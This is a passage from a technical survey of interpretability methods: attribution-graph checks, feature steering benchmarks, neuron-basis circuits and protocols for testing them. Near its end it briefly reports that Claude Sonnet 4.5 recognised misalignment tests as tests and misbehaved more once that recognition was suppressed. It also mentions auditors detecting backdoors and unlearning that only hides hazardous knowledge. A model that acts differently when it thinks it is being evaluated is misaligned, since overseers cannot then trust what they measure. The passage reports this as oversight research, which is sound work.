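By itself, an attribution graph justifies only the claim that, on one prompt and with attention held fixed, certain features account for a given share of the influence on the replacement model's output. It suggests that the original model works the same way, but Shi and colleagues reserve their strongest grade of claim for results in which someone intervened on a feature and measured a change in behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues similarly treat their graphs as hypotheses.

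Some interventions test very little. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, which excites C, then suppressing A with attention frozen is almost certain to reduce B, because the same fixed weights produced the edge. The effects on C and on the answer are more informative. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 left the estimate of the sum's rough size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the graph's separation of the paths for the last digit and the rough size. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, which contradicts the explanation that the model had answered 98 by adding 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18).

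A team that wants to make a claim about the original model should run these checks on it:

1. Suppress the first feature or group in the proposed path and measure the later features and the output. Do it once with attention frozen, to test the graph, and once with attention free to change, to find out what the model really does.

2. Fix the layers and the strength of the intervention in advance. Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. Both choices are reasonable for exploration, but they make a positive result easier to get. Report the result at zero too, and compare it with features of similar strength that the graph calls unimportant.

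3. Set the error nodes to their average values, and then the features outside the path, as in the faithfulness test. If the behaviour disappears without the errors, the path is only part of the explanation, and the claim should include the faithfulness or replacement score.

4. Repeat the intervention on new prompts that should use the same mechanism and on some that shouldn't. A graph describes one prompt, and the "during" example shows that the next prompt may use different features for the same job.

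5. For a TopK dictionary, rerun the model after each intervention instead of reading the effect from the graph, and judge the result by the output or the activation. A change in which features are active isn't enough.

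## Steering a model with features

Steering changes what a model does next by changing a feature's coefficient, the same operation circuit tracers use to test an explanation of what a model did. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues raised one feature's coefficient in Claude 3 Sonnet and shifted its responses towards the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that some features can steer a model, but a tool builder also needs to know how often they do and whether a simpler method would work better.

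### The steering procedure

To steer with feature i, the user picks a layer and a target coefficient α, then does the following on every token:

1. Encode the activation x to get the coefficients c, and decode them to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Store the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
3. Replace the coefficient c_i with α and leave the others alone.
4. Decode the edited coefficients, add the stored error back, and run the rest of the model on the result.

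Everything except the edited feature cancels out, so the new activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - c_i)\, d_i$$

If the user doesn't add the error back, the model also loses whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and the effect of that loss is mixed with the effect of the feature. A common alternative skips the encoder and adds the same multiple of d_i to every activation.

The formula shows how absorption affects steering. In the invented dictionary, the activation on "short" was (3.2, 2, 4), with a coefficient of 0 on the "starts with S" feature and 5 on the "short" feature. Setting "starts with S" to 0 to suppress the concept has no effect because the coefficient is already 0, so the first-letter component stays at 3.2. Setting the "short" feature to 0 gives (0.2, 2, 0), which removes both the word and nearly all of the first-letter information. Raising "starts with S" to 6 adds 6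 units to the activation on "short", but only 3 on a word where the coefficient was already 3.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A feature's encoder row detects a concept, and adding its decoder direction to the model's activations steers the model. Even if both match the concept, later layers may use the decoder direction for something other than producing text about that concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, to list the 20 tokens each feature promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they sharply increased the feature's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the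 highest-ranked token on the list became.

One layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect on how the model continued "She saw a", and strong steering produced "school school school". The feature apparently marks the current word as "primary", so the model predicts what usually follows that word. Steering with a "contact" feature similarly produced "lenses". A layer 22 feature with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero made the model write about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical of the last third.

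Guo, Li and Chen give a more general reason in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal on natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove that two models can agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to an edit in a direction along which the activations never varied on those prompts. No statistic computed from the prompts' activations and outputs can then determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect. The proof allows any alternative model that agrees on the observed prompts, so it rules out guaranteed predictions of an edit's effect but doesn't show that such statistics are useless in practice.

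The model's gradient supplies the missing information. The linear approximation that Marks and colleagues used to build circuits also estimates the effect of fixing feature i on an output m:

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_{\text{tokens}} (\alpha - c_i)\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$$

Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of models and dictionaries by setting single features to zero. When the output changed, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored worse than guessing partly because it read only the last token. When a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong sign.

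Gradients also helped identify the features with the largest steering effects. In 28 groups of candidates, with each feature steered at a strength equal to its highest observed coefficient, the gradient ranked the most effective feature first in 16 groups, and the probe did so in one. At five times that strength, however, most measured effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted effect. Gradients are therefore good for shortlisting features, but the effects of strong steering still need to be measured directly.

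### What AxBench measured

The most influential negative result came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 feature labels for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, from a public website of labels for Gemma Scope features. Each label became a concept that the model had to work into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), addressed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

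$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which is zero if any part is zero. Two answers from a later study with the same scoring show how it works. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a "China" feature described Beijing and scored 0.

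Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The competing methods learned each concept from up to 144 generated examples. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns a single direction used both to detect the concept and to steer the model. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

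| Method | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the examples | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

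Features performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Difference in means also had a clearly higher average score than features, but it beat them on only about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

The last two rows show that better detection doesn't necessarily mean better steering. Choosing each feature by how well it separated labelled examples raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The linear probe had a detection AUC of 0.940 but steered worse than the features did, so this problem isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

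The benchmark puts features at a disadvantage when their labels are wrong, because the other methods still learn the labelled concept from examples, while the feature steers the model towards something else. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor result partly reflects the quality of the labels. For the smaller model, they also had to steer the chat version with dictionaries trained on the base version.

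### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues replied that most of the features in AxBench were the wrong ones to steer with. They repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores:

| SAE result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

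Much of the reported two- to threefold improvement appeared before any filtering. At layer 31, repeating the test accounts for three quarters of the gain.

One reason may be the scoring. Arad's team used a different judge and averaged each of the three scores over the test answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction (C = 2, I = 0, F = 2), and another does the reverse (C = 0, I = 2, F = 2). AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first, which gives 0 both times, so the average is 0. Averaging each score first gives 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. The same steering can therefore look useless or fairly good depending on which step comes first.

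The filter also drops a concept from the average when its feature has a low output score, while the published scores for the other methods cover every concept. A user who needs one of the dropped concepts has no feature to steer with. The filtered scores therefore don't show that features had caught up with ReFT-r1, but the comparison with and without the filter is good evidence that output scores identify features that steer better. Computing an output score takes about six seconds per feature on one A40 GPU and needs no labelled examples.

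A tool can also combine features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features whose coefficients correlate best with a behaviour is not the best selection method across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were close to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests combining the features that a concept has been split into.

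### Labels from people instead of a language model

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels as well as the selection. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. For each feature and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the feature was active on a large enough share of its tokens. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They discarded rare tags, and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs. For each pair, they tried steering strengths from 100 to 575 and used 20 instructions to choose and test them.

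On several forums, the steered Gemma-2-9B matched AxBench's reported score for LoRA but not for prompting. Steering with features did nearly as well as prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap was in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in production.

The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers tested features on their 50 best pairs per forum but used a LoRA score from AxBench's original concepts, without training LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests the new concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, while they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept, so the two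 studies probably don't differ on this point. The method also steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly with a different public collection of dictionaries.

Their most surprising result is that the output score hardly mattered. Without it, the selected features still steered better than random ones, even when the researchers went back to the features' original labels. This is hard to reconcile with the gain that Arad's team got from the same score. The results may differ because matching features to the topic of a whole post favours themes over single words such as "primary", which leaves fewer bad features for the output score to remove.

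Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge made mistakes. A "training" feature made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. A "Spain" feature got 0 for a code example with comments in Spanish. Errors like these lower the scores of features with slightly inaccurate labels, even if the features have a strong and consistent effect.

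### How much of the early failure lay in the dictionary

These results don't show exactly how much each factor contributed, but selection clearly mattered. At layer 20, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 with the same dictionary, judge and scoring. The first AxBench result therefore can't be a fair estimate of what the best features in those dictionaries can do. The labels mattered too, but Jørgensen and Hansen changed the concepts at the same time, so their work doesn't isolate the labels' effect.

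Prompting's lead is weak evidence against the dictionary, because difference in means and ReFT-r1 don't use one and also scored far below prompting on Gemma-2-9B. Adding one direction at one layer may be a poor substitute for an instruction the model was trained to follow. ReFT-r1 is a fairer standard because it also steers with a single direction. Filtered features scored somewhat below it at layer 20 and somewhat above it at layer 31, so the best directions in a dictionary may be roughly as good as the ones ReFT-r1 learns, if the differences in scoring don't distort the comparison too much.

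The part of the failure caused by the dictionary itself probably comes from concepts it doesn't cover. Neither reply measured how many of AxBench's 500 concepts have at least one feature that steers well. Arad's team dropped the unsuitable features instead of looking for substitutes, and Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and looked for concepts that fit them. Tool builders usually start with a concept, so this count matters more to them than the average score of the best features.

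### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

A team could choose an SAE by its label scores if SAEs with clearer features also steered models better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs for three models, with five designs and six levels of L0. They compared each SAE's average label score with its average steering score on 100 features.

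The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between how well a dictionary's features were labeled and how well they steered was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Of two dictionaries picked at random, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, so label scores are only somewhat better than chance for choosing a dictionary to steer with. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more and negative for gated dictionaries, but these negative values were within the range of chance.

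Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence. Their measure of confidence is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. They raised one feature at a time and preferred those that changed this number most in either direction. The average steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
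|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score thus helped on a second model family and on dictionaries from another team. The evidence that the confidence measure works even better is weaker. The researchers ranked features by this measure, formed several groups, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best group for each dictionary. Reporting the same steering score that was used to choose the group exaggerates the benefit.

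They also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But this correlation compares label scores with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the steering score after selection. A dictionary that already steers well has less room to improve by a large percentage, so the result doesn't show that clear labels are irrelevant among the best features.

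### Fifteen dictionaries and one steering task

None of these studies settles how much a steering result depends on the particular dictionary. The most direct test is Kendiukhov's (2026) *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, which studied AION-1, a transformer that estimates properties of galaxies. The model receives an image and a map of where the survey's software detected a source. Moving the map by 25 pixels, without altering the image, typically changed the model's brightness estimate by 79%.

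The steering task was to undo this error by adding a vector to the model's activations at one layer. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness that the vector restores. Kendiukhov trained 15 BatchTopK dictionaries on the same activations, one for each combination of three widths and three values of k, plus two extra seeds for each width at k = 32. For each dictionary, the steering vector combined the features that were much more active with the correct map than with the displaced one. Every vector had the same length as the difference in means between the two conditions.

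With the steering strength fixed in advance, recovery ranged from 26% to 75% across the 15 dictionaries, with a median of 52%. A random vector of the same length recovered 13%, so every dictionary contained something relevant. But difference in means recovered 64%, and 13 of the dictionaries recovered less than that. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, recovered 68–73%.

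Changing only the seed had a large effect, as these recovery rates at k = 32 show:

| Width | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% |

The difference reached 18 points at the smallest width and was nearly as large at the largest. A researcher who used only the second seed could have reported that a dictionary of 32,768 features beats difference in means, but either of the other two seeds would have supported the opposite conclusion.

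Reconstruction quality did not help identify the dictionaries that steered well. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and steering with it recovered 53.5%. The best dictionary for steering left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its features were ever active. Across all 15 dictionaries, those with more unexplained variance steered slightly better (correlation about 0.33), but with so few dictionaries this could be due to chance.

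This is one study by one author, on one layer of a model that doesn't process language, so the percentages may not carry over to a chat model. The task also favours difference in means, because that method measures the shift that the steering has to reverse. Kendiukhov chose features by their coefficients instead of their measured effects, which the work by Guo's team suggests is a poor method. Better selection might have raised the scores. Training also wasn't exactly repeatable on the same hardware, so some of the difference between runs with different seeds would have appeared even with the same seed. This hardly matters to a tool builder, who can't rely on a dictionary that steers well only by luck, whether the luck came from the seed or the hardware.

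### A protocol for testing steering

1. **Use several dictionaries.** Train at least three with different seeds and repeat the whole feature selection on each. In Kendiukhov's data, the standard deviation between seeds was about 8.5 points, so an average over three seeds would still be uncertain by about 12 points either way. Three runs can expose a fragile result but can't settle a close comparison. If training is too expensive, limit the claim to the one dictionary.

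2. **Select features by their effect.** Shortlist them with gradients or output scores, then steer with each candidate on prompts set aside for selection. Include features that resemble the best one, in case the concept has split. Test one or two features at a time if the tool will use only one or two, since dictionaries with largely random decoder directions can do well on edits that combine many features.

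3. **Match the size of the intervention.** Scale every steering vector to the same length. When the tool fixes a coefficient, the actual change is α − c_i and varies from token to token, so measure its average length and give the other methods the same. If each method may choose its own best strength, let all of them search the same range, and choose on different prompts from those in the final test.

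4. **Run random vectors of the same length.** At higher strengths in Kendiukhov's experiment, the random vector's recovery rose from 13% to 48%, although it had nothing to do with the detection map. A result that doesn't clearly beat several random vectors is not evidence for the feature's label.

5. **Compare with a simple baseline.** Calculate a difference in means from the same examples that helped select the feature. For a chat model, also try asking for the behaviour in the prompt. If either works as well, the feature needs some other advantage to justify the cost of the dictionary.

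6. **Count the failures.** Report the concept, instruction and fluency scores separately, and calculate any combined score for each answer before averaging. If no feature works for a concept, give that concept a score of zero and keep it in the average.

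## Deciding whether to use the model's own neurons instead

Training a dictionary adds a second network, whose faults can affect every tool built on it. A tool builder can avoid this by working directly with the neurons in the model's MLP blocks. Several teams argued in 2026 that these neurons are more usable than they had seemed. Many researchers had moved away from them because so many looked polysemantic.

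### What a neuron provides

In the gated MLP blocks of most current language models, neuron i has the activation

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the block's output is the sum of h_i w_i over all its neurons. Here x is the block's input, g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and w is its fixed output vector. A neuron can therefore play the same role in a tool as a feature, with h as the coefficient and w as the decoder direction. The sum is exact, so there is no reconstruction error. There is also no dictionary to train, and so no seed, width or L0 to choose. A fine-tuned copy of a model keeps the original numbering, which lets an auditor compare the two models neuron by neuron without a crosscoder.

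Neurons also have drawbacks. Their activations can be positive or negative. If g·x is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u·x is 3 and about −5.3 when u·x is −3, and in the second case the neuron adds the opposite vector. Each sign, or pole, can have its own meaning, so a neuron may need two labels. Few activations are exactly zero, so the tool needs a rule for ignoring weak ones. A builder who finds no neuron for a concept also can't add one, but a wider dictionary might contain a suitable feature.

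Neurons describe only the MLP blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be orthogonal. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, a tool that reads the residual stream would still have to separate those vectors.

### Circuits as sparse as those from dictionaries

Marks's team found that a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of a behaviour, while fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons of this kind wrongly treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as its neurons, instead of the activations h inside the block. The nonlinearity acts separately on each activation in h but not on the output coordinates, so training is more likely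 to align computations with individual activations than with individual output coordinates.

The team repeated the subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. The SAEs used for comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output coordinates, but somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

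A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. Marks's team had averaged gradients over ten points between two inputs. RelP needs only one backward pass because it first makes the model nearly linear on the prompt by freezing the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) part of SiLU. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output score.

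Gated MLP blocks need a correction. With s as the frozen part, the activation is

$$h = s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$$

The input x appears twice in this product, so multiplying x by the gradient gives 2h. In the example above, the neuron's inputs would receive a total attribution of 10.6 for an activation of 5.3. After three such blocks, the total would be eight times too large. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product so that the attributions add up to the right total.

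With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's task performance. Neurons also came close to SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, so SAEs weren't disadvantaged by losing the part of the activations they fail to reconstruct.

This is good evidence that sparsity alone doesn't justify training a dictionary for circuit tracing. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the test averaged out only the MLP neurons outside the circuit while attention kept working normally. The 200 neurons therefore explain what the MLP blocks contribute, but not what attention does. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the team also needed about 100,000 links between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to inspect.

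### From a neuron circuit to an explanation

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An automatic trace found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups Anthropic researchers had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model.

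The team then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", five of the six, at least one multiplier changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

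These interventions are evidence about the original model, although choosing the strength for each group makes a positive result easier to get. The diagram shows only 9% of the neurons in the trace, and the team had already excluded 12 neurons by hand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Researchers who work without a dictionary therefore still have to group and label neurons, and many mistakes in attribution graphs arise from grouping and labelling.

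Some transcoder features are hard to distinguish from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes features whose encoder row, decoder direction and pattern of activity all closely match a single neuron. With extra alignment during training, the other features became sparse combinations of neurons, with little loss in reconstruction quality. Anyone who already has a transcoder should check whether an important feature closely matches a neuron. If it does, they can repeat the experiment on the neuron itself, so that the result doesn't depend on the dictionary's seed.

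### The case against the classic evidence

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that if superposition is why neurons looked so confusing, then which concepts share a neuron is nearly arbitrary. Researchers would then have to untangle those concepts before they could study anything else.

Much of the classic evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to use. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post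 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share.

The retraining experiments are stronger evidence than these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the main cause, they should have mixed more unrelated concepts instead.

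Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting additional cases related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic.

Evidence from image models can't settle how language models work, and the evidence from language models is much less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and tool builders should treat the 90% figure the same way.

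### Tests of sparsity and description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) quantifies parts of this argument. The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts.

The first experiment tested whether the model's predictions depend on its weak activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its activations, so a tool can ignore most activations with a modest loss of accuracy.

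They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by function rather than topic, based on which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others may need labels with more than one part. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally had a separate role involving tornadoes.

Finally, the team had AI agents write descriptions and tested them in three ways:

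- A judge used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- A simulator predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

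The second test is the most useful for a tool builder because it measures the effect on the model. The first, like most label scores, gives little information about how often the neuron fails to activate when the described concept is present. The third shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but not that it identifies everything that does. All three results are most convincing for strong activations, so they provide little evidence that a monitor could detect faint signs of a concept.

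### What neurons contribute to the output

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggest labelling a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. The topics share only the name "John", which the neuron promotes in both. Its existing automated description, based on when it was active, didn't mention John.

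To read an output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages gradients from many token positions into one linear map per layer and shows which concepts a direction represents. They used it to estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one topic, as the "John" neuron shows, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens that mostly discards those gradients.

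Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were harder to isolate, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A tool for removing a piece of knowledge therefore usually can't do so by changing a single neuron.

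### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open models on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most, its automated description and its J-lens reading, so this required no labelled examples of the target concept.

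These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The "John" neuron suggests why the neurons compared better at steering than at detection. Mentions of password tools also activate it, so it would raise false alarms as a detector of Gospel references, but its output vector promotes the same name in both contexts. As with SAE features, how well a neuron detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it will steer.

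For a team with no labelled examples, neurons are therefore an easy first option to try for either task. But matching trained steering methods is a modest standard, because prompting beat all of them on average in AxBench.

Neurons may be most useful for finding out what fine-tuning has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, that models had gained through training. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

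### Whether the picture holds at scale

The news article on Cammarata's essay, which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes some objections to the case for neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. He could be right even if 90% of neurons had a clear job, because labelling a network's parts doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

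A measurement from late November shows how large that problem could become. In a post by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, researchers tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges's team had measured, and counted how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell:

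| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also found that the model in Goodfire's test is less sparse than the headline suggests. That test kept 7.8% of the expert neurons but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the figure to about 18%, or 12% if all the active neurons compete for places together.

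Some of the apparent clarity of expert neurons may come from the router, which can send similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group used a standard clustering method instead of the router to sort the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

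These counts are compatible with Arora's circuits of 200 neurons, because those circuits handle one grammatical choice, while the new counts are for predicting text in general. The counts also don't clearly favor dictionaries. A set of dictionaries with 100 active features in each of 60 layers would use only 6,000 features per token, but it would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%, given how often circuit tracers' replacement models change the most likely next token. A fair comparison would measure dictionaries and neurons at the same loss.

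### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Recent changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic went beyond sparse autoencoders, though some readers take them as verdicts on the method. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

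As one example, they say they spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs without a clear idea of what a better score would let anyone do. They still consider SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but they think a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour because it was good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and SAEs did not beat this simpler method.

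Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. Another is the need to investigate actual incidents of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems.

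The reasons the two teams gave for their changes support choosing units by how well they perform on the task at hand. They don't favor neurons over features, because decomposing a whole model into neurons is the same kind of long-term project as decomposing it into features.

### Conditions that favour each

Neurons are the better starting point for tracing a computation through MLP blocks and for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. They also suit models with no good public dictionary, and projects that examine many training checkpoints, where training a separate dictionary for each would take too much compute. In each case the tool should use strong activations, treat positive and negative activations separately, and label each neuron by its output as well as its input.

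A dictionary makes more sense where the model has no suitable neurons, such as in the residual stream, attention outputs or text embeddings. It also has an advantage in exploring a large collection of texts for unknown patterns, because a short list of active features is easier to search than thousands of weakly active neurons. If the concept is already known and labelled examples are available, a linear probe is usually a better detector than either features or neurons.

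For circuit tracing, a builder who has both sparse autoencoder features and neurons can compare them by counting how many of each it takes to reach a faithfulness target, such as 0.8, on the same held-out prompts. The builder sets the autoencoder's error nodes to their average values, since nobody can interpret them. If the features can't reach the target without those nodes, the neurons are the better choice.

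## Designing a tool that tolerates a flawed dictionary

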